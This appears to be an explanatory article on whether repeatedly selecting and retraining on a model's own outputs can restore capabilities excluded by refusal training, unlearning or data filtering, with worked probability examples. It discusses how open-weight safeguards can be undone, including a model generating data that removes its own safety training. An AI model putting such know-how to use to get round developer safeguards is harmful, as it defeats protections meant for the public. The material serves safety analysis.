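# Can curated self-generated data restore capabilities that training deliberately excluded?

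## What is an excluded capability, and what is a generate-select-retrain loop?

Developers of large language models sometimes want a model to lack a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. An *excluded capability* is something a model would have learned to do, or would do, if its developer hadn't prevented it. Developers can act before, during or after the main stage of training, and the timing strongly affects how much of the ability remains in the model.

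In a *generate-select-retrain loop*, someone samples outputs from a model, keeps some of them, trains the model on those, and repeats the process. Developers use similar loops to make models better at mathematics and programming. It is much less obvious whether the loop could also restore an ability that a developer deliberately excluded.

### How a model learns and answers

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, meaning a word or a fragment of one. Its *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that determine those probabilities. In *pretraining*, the developer feeds the model an enormous and varied body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) collects evidence that models learn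 most of their core knowledge at this stage, so the choice of pretraining text strongly affects what the model can do later.

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a developer training a general model further on radiological images. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model using feedback on its own attempts. Rewards make similar outputs more likely, and penalties make them less likely. A reward is checkable when it comes from a test with a definite result, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. Checkable rewards suit mathematics and code better than essays.

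A program gets an answer from a model by *sampling*. It draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and draws the next. Because each draw is random, asking the same question a hundred times can yield a hundred different answers, a few of them very unlike the rest.

An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Most such releases leave out the training data, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

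### Ways to exclude a capability

The simplest method is *refusal training*, in which the developer trains a finished model to decline certain requests. The model learned the capability in pretraining and still has it. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open-weight models, does not count refusals as a durable safeguard, because anyone holding the weights can train them away. Before releasing its Inkling models, as Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes, the company trained variants to comply with harmful requests and tested those, so as to measure what the refusals were covering. (It found nothing beyond what existing open-weight models could already do.)

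*Unlearning* changes an already trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, give the aim a formal statement. Let p\* be the output distribution of a model that the developer has retrained without the unwanted data. Unlearning looks for a distribution p_u as close to it as possible:

p_u = argmin over p of D(p, p\*)

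Here D is some measure of the distance between two distributions. Retraining would reach p\* by definition, but it is expensive, so unlearning methods alter the existing model or its inputs. *Gradient ascent* reverses the usual training objective on the unwanted text, which makes that text less probable. Another common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted topic towards a random direction.

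The formula concerns only outputs, and two models can give the same answer to every test question but differ in what their weights encode. Ren and colleagues therefore distinguish between methods that aim to remove knowledge and methods that aim only to keep it out of the model's outputs. They report growing evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge behave as if they only suppress it. A model that has undergone unlearning did learn the capability, and it is safer to assume that much of it is still there.

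*Data filtering* removes documents or single tokens on a topic before training starts. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the research group EleutherAI worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford to filter whole documents. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the data. They flagged suspect documents with a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, and in the more refined version they used a small classifier to choose which of those to drop. One model, the *unfiltered twin*, was trained on the full data. Such a twin is the standard of comparison in this kind of work because any difference in ability between it and a filtered model must come from the filter. The best filters brought scores close to chance on roughly 1,200 multiple-choice questions about biological-risk background knowledge, with little loss elsewhere.

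*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters training data token by token, because a single document can mix content a developer wants with content they want to exclude. One sample text praises the water efficiency of hydroponic farming and mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing. With document-level filtering, a developer who wants no medicine in the model must either drop the whole article, including the farming content, or keep the mention of bacteria. In one variant of token filtering, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training signal for predicting them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. With any of these methods, the model never learns the capability, except from whatever the filter misses.

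Filtering withholds text on a topic but doesn't train the model against it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) does both, through *active suppression during pretraining*. It removes the most medical documents from the corpus, up to a fifth of all tokens, and trains on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The finished models did worse at medicine than models trained with filtering alone, even on medical text and exam questions that weren't used in the gradient ascent steps. They also did worse at biology, though by less. The developer never had a medically competent model to restrain, because the model was trained on the removed documents only with the objective reversed, and those steps also worked against any medicine it picked up from the remaining corpus.

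Another pretraining method lets the model learn the unwanted knowledge but tries to confine it to designated parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this with selective gradient masking. The developer can then remove those parameters, which is supposed to leave a model without the capability.

These methods differ greatly in how well they withstand retraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that undoing strict filtering takes orders of magnitude more compute than undoing safeguards added after pretraining.

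### Suppressed, trace and absent

The loop depends on the state of the capability in a particular model, whichever method produced that state. Medical knowledge is a convenient example because it is harmless and researchers already use it as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities. Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to show those capabilities, so they tried to exclude medical knowledge while preserving biology. Glarou and Jaggi followed their example.

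A *suppressed* capability is one the model learned and still largely encodes, but no longer shows in ordinary use. For example, a model might read millions of health pages in pretraining and learn to explain why lips get dry. If its developer then trains it to decline all health questions, the model stops giving those explanations, even though the weights that produced them have hardly changed.

Suppression comes in degrees, and some of what a model once memorised may be impractical to recover. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) studied pairs of people and email addresses that a model had memorised before the experimenters made them harder to retrieve. Training on model-generated data restored some of the pairs when the addresses had a recognisable structure, but almost none when the addresses were random 12-character strings.

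A *trace* is a weak, rarely expressed form of a capability, learned from the little relevant data that got through the filter. Suppose the developer filters out the health pages, but the hydroponics article and a few thousand others like it stay in. The model may then connect salmonella with food and illness, and occasionally say something correct about it. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 was trained on English documents containing occasional French phrases, and its developers could still get basic French out of it.

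A capability is *absent* if the model never learned it, so sampling produces it no more often than guessing would. For medicine, this means that the filter removed everything useful and the model couldn't learn medicine from the remaining text. Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models look close to this. They scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and they almost always misused medical words in free text. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". But a chance score doesn't prove absence, because small models can score near chance even when they have learned a little. Glarou and Jaggi therefore measured how much probability a model gave to the text of the correct answer, which can detect slight learning that a count of right answers misses.

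"Absent" also refers only to the weights, because a model can still use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. When EleutherAI put the relevant scientific abstract into the prompt, its filtered models answered nearly as well as an otherwise identical unfiltered model.

The word "suppression" in Glarou and Jaggi's title could mislead. Their models never had a working version of the capability, so in the terms used here it is a trace or absent.

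### The loop, step by step

One round of the loop goes like this:

1. Sample: put a set of questions to the model and draw several outputs for each.
2. Select: keep the outputs that someone or something judges good, and discard the rest.
3. Retrain: fine-tune the model on the outputs that remain.
4. Repeat: start again from the retrained model.

The *selector* is whoever or whatever decides which outputs to keep. It can be a person who doesn't intend to train a model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes users of the image generator Midjourney, who see four images for each request and pick one to enlarge. Their picks have ended up in a dataset of the kind developers train on. The selector can also be a second model trained to predict human preferences.

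A *checker* is a selector that determines by computation whether an output is correct, such as a test suite that runs a piece of code or a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The model can also score its own outputs, for instance by rating each answer and keeping the highest-rated ones. Like the loop, reinforcement learning with a checkable reward samples outputs and checks them, but it can also learn from failures, which the plain loop discards.

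In medicine, it matters a lot who or what selects the outputs. If a model with very little medical knowledge produces eight explanations of dry lips, a doctor who keeps the correct one adds knowledge that the model may lack. A program can easily check that an explanation is grammatical but has no simple way to check that it is true. If the model does the rating, it must rely on the same thin knowledge that produced the explanations. An excluded programming skill would be different because a checker might be easy to build.

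In *distillation*, a student model trains on the outputs of a different model, called the teacher. The distinction from training on self-generated data matters because the teacher may have learned what the student's developer filtered out.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

A selector can only keep what the model produces, so it helps to know how often a good output turns up. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Take a made-up test of four problems:

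| Problem | Success per attempt | Solved within 10 attempts | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| B | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% |
| C | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average (expected pass@k) | 15% | 44% | 66% |

The same model solves 15% or 66% of the test, depending on how many tries it gets. *Coverage* is how much probability the starting model gives to the desired outputs. It is high for A, low for C and zero for D. If a few rounds of the loop raise the success rate on B from 10% to 90%, pass@1 jumps but pass@100 hardly moves. This is *sharpening*, which only makes outputs the model could already produce more frequent. If the model began to solve D, that would be *expansion*, which means gaining outputs that the starting model could not produce within any practical number of samples.

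The word "practical" matters in that definition. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, someone with a fast checker and plenty of computing power might find that success, but a person reading answers one by one would not.

On a multiple-choice test with four options, pure guessing picks the right answer at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. A high pass@10 on such a test is therefore almost no evidence that a capability is present, unless the experimenter compares it with the score expected from guessing.

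### Why the question matters

Nobody can recall published weights. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor use, ban users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts all of these options as permanently lost once the weights are released. The institute put open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, close to the 6 to 7 months in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Using a different comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model only 93 days behind in early December 2026.

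The developer's restrictions therefore have to withstand people who can retrain the model as they like after release. Researchers measure this by the *relearning cost*, which is the amount of fine-tuning data or compute needed to bring an excluded capability up to the level of an unrestricted model. Most tests of filtering give the attacker real text on the excluded topic. EleutherAI does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited amounts of such text, but hopes it will be enough against people who have little of it.

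The loop matters to that hope because a user without the excluded data can still generate as much of the model's own output as they can pay for. Tse and colleagues already regard this as a working way to remove refusals, since an aligned model can itself supply the examples that undo its safety training. Filtering is harder to judge. Tse and colleagues hold that no user can reactivate a capability the model never learned, but Thinking Machines is less sure. The company expects that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings, which a model has to read and cannot work out by reasoning, but it leaves open that a capable enough model might re-derive what the filter removed.

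## What does repeated selection do to a model's probabilities?

Ferbach and colleagues built a mathematical model of what happens when a developer trains an image or text generator on outputs its users selected, such as the one image out of four that a Midjourney user chooses to enlarge. Their main prediction is that repeated selection can turn an output the generator almost never produces into one it produces most of the time, as long as the generator produces it at all.

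### One round of picking

Suppose a model draws K outputs for the same request. Each output x has a reward r(x), a number for how much the selector likes it. The selector leans towards high rewards but doesn't always take the favourite. The chance of picking output x_k is

e^r(x_k) / (e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_K))

If three outputs have reward 0 and a fourth has reward 1, the selector picks the fourth 48% of the time and each of the others about 17% of the time.

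The developer then trains the next model on the picks alone. Ferbach and colleagues assume perfect training, meaning that there are unlimited picks and the new model reproduces their distribution exactly. If p_t(x) is the probability of output x after t rounds, the update is

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) · H(x)

H(x) = K · (average chance that x beats K − 1 rivals drawn from the same model)

The factor K appears because x had K chances to be drawn. An output x becomes more common when H(x) is above 1 and rarer when H(x) is below 1.

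An output's chance of winning cannot exceed 1, so H(x) cannot exceed K. The output's probability therefore grows at most K-fold per round, however strongly the selector prefers it. With four samples it can at most quadruple, and a milder preference gives slower growth. For example, a rare output with reward 1 has about a 0.48 chance of winning against outputs with reward 0, so its probability grows by a factor of 4 × 0.48, or about 1.9.

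As K becomes very large, H(x) approaches e^r(x) divided by the model's average value of e^r. The update then multiplies every probability by e^r(x) and rescales the results to add up to one. The rare output in the example would become about 2.7 times as likely each round, so choosing from a very large pool is not dramatically more powerful than choosing from four unless the preference is strong.

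### Many rounds

Repeating the large-K update t times gives a simple result:

p_t(x) is proportional to p_0(x) · e^(t·r(x))

The same expression appears in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots on people's preferences. RLHF looks for the distribution p that maximises

(average reward under p) − β · KL(p ‖ p_0)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far p has moved from the starting model p_0, and β sets how heavily the training penalises that movement. The solution is proportional to p_0(x) · e^(r(x)/β). The two expressions agree when β = 1/t, so ten rounds of picking correspond to RLHF with a penalty of 0.1, and a hundred rounds to a penalty of 0.01. Users who only click on their favourite images carry out the same optimisation without ever writing down a reward.

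For any K of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises each round by an amount that depends on how much e^r varies between outputs. This average stops rising only when all the model's outputs have the same reward. By their Theorem 2.1, the loop converges to the starting distribution, p_0, with every output below the top reward removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. If two answers tie for the top reward and the starting model gives them in a ratio of three to one, the final model gives only those two answers, in the same ratio. The theorem requires the starting model to give the top-reward outputs a positive total probability.

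"Highest reward" here means the highest among outputs the starting model can produce. If p_t(x) is zero, multiplying it by H(x) leaves it at zero, however highly the selector would rate x. Suppose a doctor wants a correct explanation of dry lips, but the model only produces wrong ones. The loop would still converge, but on the wrong explanations that the doctor rates highest.

The conclusion that zero stays zero comes from treating every output as a separate item with its own probability. In a neural network, all outputs depend on the same weights, so training on the selected outputs also changes the probability of similar outputs that were not selected. A model that trains on correct two-digit sums may improve at three-digit ones. Each selection also adds a little information from the selector, which the update does not track separately. The conclusion is therefore exact for selection with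 perfect fitting, but only a first approximation for neural networks.

### From one in a million to most of the time

Consider the most favourable case for amplification. A behaviour has probability p, the user sees four samples per request, and the user always picks the behaviour when any of the four shows it. After one round, the pass@k formula with k = 4 gives its probability as 1 − (1 − p)^4. Each further round raises the chance of *not* seeing the behaviour to the fourth power again. After t rounds the probability is

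p_t = 1 − (1 − p)^(4^t)

| Round | Starting from 1 in 100 | Starting from 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.0016% |
| 4 | 92% | 0.026% |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 0.41% |
| 8 | nearly 100% | 6.3% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 65% |
| 11 | nearly 100% | 98% |

Ten rounds are enough because 4^10 is just over a million. The probability almost quadruples each round while the behaviour is rare. Growth slows once several of the four samples often show it, because the user can still pick only one. Someone testing the model after five rounds would find the behaviour in about one output in a thousand and might well miss it, although five more rounds would make it dominant. The milder preference from earlier gives 1.9-fold growth per round, so a millionfold increase takes about 21 rounds.

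### The first example has to turn up

The formula assumes unlimited samples. Suppose instead that the user makes 10,000 requests per round and gets four samples for each. Those 40,000 samples contain, on average, 0.04 instances of a one-in-a-million behaviour, and there is a 96% chance that they contain none. If they contain none, the user has no instance to pick. Under perfect training, the next model would then give the behaviour a probability of exactly zero, and it would never return.

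In the other 4% of cases, an instance usually appears once. The user picks it, which makes it one of the 10,000 picks and raises its probability a hundredfold to one in 10,000. The next round then contains four instances on average and has a 98% chance of containing at least one, so the probability nearly always keeps growing from there. Average growth across all cases is still fourfold, but that average combines many complete failures with a few large jumps.

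The number of draws therefore matters as much as the number of rounds. It takes about three million draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour at least once. Reading them at ten seconds each would take one person nearly a year without breaks.

Unlike the idealised version, a real language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. It calculates next-token probabilities by computing a score for each token, exponentiating it and dividing by the total, an operation called *softmax*, and the exponential of any finite score is positive. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in the Apple paper *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* that some probability remains even on tokens that training is meant to eliminate. Every possible text, including a correct answer to any medical question, therefore has a positive probability under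 every such model. A behaviour that fails to appear in one round may also stay close to its old probability, which would give the user another 4% chance in the next.

Repeated selection hardly helps when a capability is absent. A model builds an answer token by token, and the probabilities multiply. If a correct answer depends on 50 particular tokens and the model gives each a 1% chance, the whole answer comes up about once in 10^100 attempts. Under the formula above, it would become common after about 166 rounds, but selection needs a correct answer to start from, and no feasible amount of computing would produce one.

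Common sampling settings make it even harder to restore an excluded capability. *Top-k* sampling considers only the k most likely tokens at each step. *Top-p* sampling considers only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either method sets every other token's probability to exactly zero during generation.

### Training without selection

One might expect a model that trains on its own unselected outputs to reinforce its habits. On average, it doesn't. Training on an output y moves the weights in the direction ∇ log p(y), the direction that makes y more likely. The model produces y with probability p(y), so the average direction is

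Σ p(y) · ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The first step holds because ∇ log p(y) equals ∇p(y)/p(y), and the last because probabilities always add up to one. Training on one output raises its probability and lowers the total probability of the others, but the gradients cancel exactly when averaged over the model's own distribution. A selector breaks this balance by making some outputs more common in the training data than in that distribution.

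*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) tested the argument on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its own answers. In the standard version, the researchers used top-p sampling and trained the model on each answer twice. After four rounds, the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, had fallen by 60%. When the researchers removed both features, entropy stayed flat, as the argument predicts, though they ran that version only once. Even in the standard version, accuracy on a separate set of 600 exam questions hardly changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%.

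But changing how the model samples can be useful. Zhang and colleagues had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained the models on those solutions without checking whether they worked. The share of problems that one 30-billion-parameter model solved on the first attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The sampling procedure cut off unlikely tokens and changed the *temperature*, a setting that makes the remaining probabilities more or less even. The training data therefore followed a different distribution from the model's own, so the average update was no longer zero.

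One proposed explanation is that, at many positions in code, only one token is right but a long tail of wrong ones keeps some probability. Training on samples drawn with that tail cut off teaches the model to avoid it. Where several continuations could work, the same procedure keeps the good alternatives available.

Training on truncated samples improves the model only when the likely tokens are the good ones. It lowers the score of each cut token in proportion to that token's current probability, whether or not the token is correct. If a filtered model retains a little medical knowledge, but the right medical word is usually among its unlikely tokens, this training would make that word even less likely.

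### When the model is its own selector

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) examines when a model that scores its own answers can improve without outside information. It starts from the observation that models are often better at recognising good answers than at producing them. The simplest self-score is the probability the model gives to the whole answer. This is easy to compute for a given answer, but finding the highest-scoring answer can be extremely hard.

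*Greedy decoding*, which chooses the most likely token at every step, often fails to produce the most likely complete answer. Suppose an answer begins with "The" 60% of the time and "A" 40% of the time. "The" has ten equally likely continuations, and "A" has only one. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and ends on an answer with a probability of 6%, although the answer that starts with "A" has a probability of 40%.

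Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" for training that concentrates a model on the answers it scores highest. Their theory covers the special case where the target is the starting model's own most likely answer to each question. They first analyse a single round of the loop, which samples N answers per question, keeps the most likely one, and fine-tunes the model on the answers it kept.

The number of samples it takes depends on the *coverage coefficient*:

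C = average over questions of 1 / (probability of the model's most likely answer)

If that probability is one in 100 on every question, C is 100. A large C means poor coverage. Because the formula averages reciprocals, a few difficult questions can dominate the result. If the probability is one in ten on half the questions and one in a million on the rest, C is about 500,000.

Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a total number of samples roughly proportional to C. The keep-the-best method comes close to this limit. It needs on the order of C/ε samples per question to succeed on all but a fraction ε of questions, or roughly 2,000 per question when C is 100 and the failure rate is 5%.

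Their experiments used 50 samples per question. Training one small model, Phi3.5-Mini, on its own most likely answers raised its accuracy on a set of competition-style mathematics problems by 19%, in relative terms, over the original model with greedy decoding. The gain was 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on primary-school arithmetic. In separate tests without training, choosing from more answers sometimes made the results worse, partly because some models were weak at the task, so their own probabilities were a poor guide to quality.

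*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes such gains as computational rather than statistical, meaning that the information was already in the model and training makes a good answer easier to reach.

Huang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning with *online exploration*, in which the model receives a bonus for trying responses it has learned little about, can relax the coverage condition. The bound on the number of samples then depends on how hard the family of possible models is to explore, rather than on C. In a simplified family of models with d features, the keep-the-best method can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with d, while the number needed by the exploring method grows only polynomially.

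This result is too narrow to show that exploration can generally find answers that sampling never would. The method needs access to the model's probability for any answer, including ones the model did not sample, and a clear gap in probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up. It also exploits regularities in the family of models, and Huang and colleagues expect it to depend on coverage again in the worst case.

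Using fewer samples does not necessarily reduce computing time. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) showed that poor coverage of near-optimal responses still limits computational efficiency when a learner explores by sampling, according to *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026).

For excluded capabilities, the larger limitation is that sharpening targets the answer the starting model already rates most probable. Exploration in this theory finds that answer more efficiently. If a model without medical training assigns the highest probability to "a type of bacteria" as the description of a bone cyst, successful sharpening will make it give that description more reliably.

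### Lost diversity and amplified bias

A model trained for many rounds on generated data can undergo *model collapse*, in which its outputs become narrower, rare content disappears and performance eventually falls. This can happen even when the average update is zero. An output with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being missing from 10,000 samples. In other runs it appears two or three times and its probability rises, which keeps the average constant. But under perfect training, an output missing from the samples never returns, while an increase can later be reversed, so rare outputs disappear one by one. A trace is one of these rare outputs, so a loop without a selector that favours it is more likely to erase it than to strengthen it.

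Selection narrows the model faster because it removes low-reward outputs by design. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, added the assumption that users' tastes shift towards whatever the model shows them. Under that assumption, a model trained only on users' picks can end up producing a single output. If one output starts with a large enough lead in both the model's probabilities and users' tastes, it becomes the only one the model produces.

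More varied selection can prevent this. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), each selection uses one of two reward functions, chosen at random. When the two functions favour sufficiently distinct outputs, the model keeps both kinds, in proportions close to how often each function is used.

Selection also amplifies preferences that the selector may not know about. Ferbach and colleagues showed this by training an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes. In each round they generated 50,000 images, used rewards from a separate image classifier to select 2,500, and retrained the generator on those.

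In one experiment, the reward was the classifier's estimate that an image showed an aeroplane. Over ten rounds the generator collapsed to aeroplanes, as the theory predicts. In the next experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whichever class that was. This reward did not explicitly favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the proportions of classes among the generated images became steadily more uneven.

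A reader who selects medical explanations and finds confident ones more convincing would amplify confidence along with any real accuracy. A model that selects by its own confidence has a similar weakness. When Sumit and colleagues kept only the more confident half of the answers in each round, the model became more overconfident than when they kept a random half, though this was a single run. They also cite a theoretical result by Yi and colleagues (2025) that the early gains in loops with an outside verifier level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

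### Selectors who work against each other

When a developer trains on choices made by the public, some of the people choosing may be hostile. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays users to pick bad outputs on a competitor's platform. Some picks follow a malicious reward and the rest follow an honest one. The effect of repeated retraining on these picks depends on the covariance between the two rewards, which measures whether they tend to be high for the same outputs. If it is positive, the honest reward keeps rising despite the attack. If it is negative, the honest reward may oscillate or fall.

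In the four-sample example, suppose malicious users always pick a rare behaviour when they see it and honest users never do. The behaviour's probability is multiplied by about 4φ each round, so it grows only if more than a quarter of users are malicious. If honest users are indifferent to the behaviour, the factor is 1 + 3φ, and any number of malicious users makes it grow. In that case, with 10% of users malicious, a millionfold increase would take about 53 rounds.

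Models may also train on one another's outputs, in which case one model's users influence what another learns. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) examines this situation, and Wei, Xie and their co-authors summarise the paper's conclusion as a warning that even well-meant selection can backfire.

### Mixing in reference data

A developer can restrain the loop by adding reference data to each round, usually real data or samples from the original model. Let s be the share of self-generated picks in the training data. The update becomes

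p_(t+1)(x) = (1 − s) · p_ref(x) + s · p_t(x) · H(x)

where p_ref is the distribution of the reference data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r still ends up higher than in the reference data. They also prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference distribution if s is below 1/K.

For a rare behaviour, the share of training data that consists of users' picks makes a large difference. Suppose the model gives four samples per request, the user always picks the behaviour when it appears, and its rate in the reference data is one in a million. If picks make up one-sixth of the training data, the probability stays below 2.5 in a million however many rounds the developer runs. Above one quarter, selection amplifies the behaviour faster than the reference data dilutes it, and its probability climbs far above the reference rate. At one half, the probability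 roughly doubles each round until it nears its limit of about 46% of all outputs, close to the 50% of training data that consists of picks.

In the image experiments, Ferbach and colleagues repeated the confidence-based selection with two-thirds real photographs in each round. The ten classes stayed roughly equal in size, while the average reward rose at first and then levelled off. Wei, Xie and their co-authors prove that, with a sufficiently large share of reference data, the loop reaches the same end point from any starting distribution, so an early lead no longer decides the outcome. Even with reference data, Wei and Zhang's guarantee of improvement fails when the hostile selectors' rewards are negatively related to the honest ones.

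The reference data must also be free of the excluded topic. Otherwise the first term in the update adds the unwanted outputs directly, even if the model's own probability for them was zero. Anyone who retrains an open-weight model can leave the reference data out.

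## Where can new information come from?

Repeatedly training a model on a selection of its own outputs can make a rare output common, as long as the model sometimes produces it. It is less clear whether this process can also teach the model something its training data never contained. Two writers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about this in 2022. In *Bootstrapping Language Models*, harsimony (2022) imagined a model that writes short stories, trains on the best of them and repeats the process. On this view, the quality of the filter limits how good the stories can get, because they would stop improving once whoever filtered them could no longer tell a very good story from an excellent one.

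Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, replied that the filter might not matter much and the better question is where new information comes from. A model may have learned an ability in pretraining but rarely use it, as with GPT-3's French translation. Training on a few good outputs can bring that ability out, but Gwern called this "a trick that only works once". If the model never had any hint of a French noun's grammatical gender, it can't work out the gender by thinking.

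Each of them is right about part of the problem, and counting the information in a selector's choices shows which part.

### How much one pick can supply

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A selector who picks one of K outputs supplies at most log₂ K bits, however long the outputs are, because the selector communicates only which one was picked. A teacher who picks the best of four essays written by a model supplies at most two bits, and a teacher who picks from a thousand supplies at most about ten. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove this limit for choosing among several trained models in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, and the same argument covers choosing among outputs.

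Picking an output changes the model by even less. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that always keeping the highest-rated of K outputs produces a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is at most ln K − (K − 1)/K. For four outputs, the bound is a little under one bit.

The limit also explains why a selector sometimes needs an enormous number of samples. Suppose the missing fact is a six-digit number and the model can only guess it at random. Identifying one number in a million takes about 20 bits. A selector who can only recognise the complete number needs about a million samples before the right one appears. Feedback on each digit separately reduces this to about sixty samples, ten per digit, though the selector still supplies the same 20 bits.

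A few bits can still make a large difference to a test score. Mao and colleagues trained OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model with many published intermediate versions, using reinforcement learning in which a coin toss decided every reward. The rewards carried no information about which answers were correct. One version started at 13.5% on newly generated arithmetic problems, and four of its eight training runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. Testing all eight runs and keeping the best one supplies at most three bits.

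The model had just begun a stage of training that included similar school problems. The coin-toss training made what it had learned easier to use, but those three bits contained no arithmetic. A much earlier version of the same model gained less than one percentage point on average, even when the rewards were correct. In some later versions, random rewards lowered the average score.

### The gender of a French noun

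In French, a chair (*la chaise*) is feminine and an armchair (*le fauteuil*) is masculine, and the words' meanings don't explain the difference. If a model has no information about a noun's gender and writes "le" and "la" equally often, it lacks exactly one bit. When it writes four phrases with the noun, at least one has the right article 15 times out of 16. A selector who knows French can keep that phrase, and after one round of training with perfect fitting, the model gets the noun right 94% of the time.

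Beirami and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which two outputs are equally likely and the selector prefers one of them. The distribution moves by at most one bit, however many samples the selector chooses from. More samples make the right article more likely to appear, but there is nothing else to learn about the noun's gender.

To fix 10,000 such nouns, the selector must supply 10,000 bits, about as much data as 1,250 characters of plain text. Supplying them takes at least 10,000 picks, or about 28 hours at ten seconds each. A selector who knows all the genders could type them in instead. Selection has an advantage when the selector can recognise right answers more easily than produce them, or when a computer does the picking.

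A selector who knows no French might prefer the phrase that sounds nicer. If that preference is unrelated to grammatical gender, the selections provide no information about French, and the model arrives at the right gender only by chance.

By contrast, letting the model vote on its own answers can raise accuracy, but only once. Suppose the model chooses the right gender 60% of the time for 800 nouns and 40% of the time for another 200, for an overall accuracy of 56%. If we sample many answers per noun and retrain the model on the majority answers, it gets the 800 right and the 200 wrong, so accuracy rises to 80%. The model is now more firmly wrong about the 200 than before. Another round changes nothing because the majority answers stay the same, which is why Gwern expected a single gain from majority voting.

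The gender of a French noun is partly predictable. Nearly all nouns ending in *-tion* are feminine, so a model that has learned the pattern can guess the gender of a new one. A model can also learn a noun's gender from a little outside information. *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models* (2024) describes an experiment in which two kinds of language model learned the gender of an unfamiliar noun from one or two examples and applied it in grammatical contexts where they had never seen the noun, although they leaned towards the masculine. The experimenters changed only the numbers that represent words, so the models must already have encoded how gender works in French. A model that had never learned the agreement rules would have needed information about those too.

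If an excluded capability consists of facts like these, harsimony's ceiling is close to correct. The loop can add what the selector knows or can check, a little with each choice, and how far the model generalizes from each fact depends on what it already knows.

### What a learner can gain from computation

Games such as Go look like an exception. Gwern pointed out that Go programs improve by playing against themselves with nothing resembling a filter, because a program that has the rules can try out any position. harsimony replied that the opponent acts as the filter. A learner soon wins every game against an opponent that moves at random and loses every game against a superhuman one, so the results are predictable and it learns nothing from them.

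If the learner wins with probability p, the result of a game carries at most −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is one bit when p is 50% but only 0.08 bits when p is 99%. An opponent that improves along with the learner keeps the games close, so their results stay informative. Gwern objected that a lost game also shows the learner roughly 80 good moves to copy. But that information comes from a stronger player, which self-play lacks.

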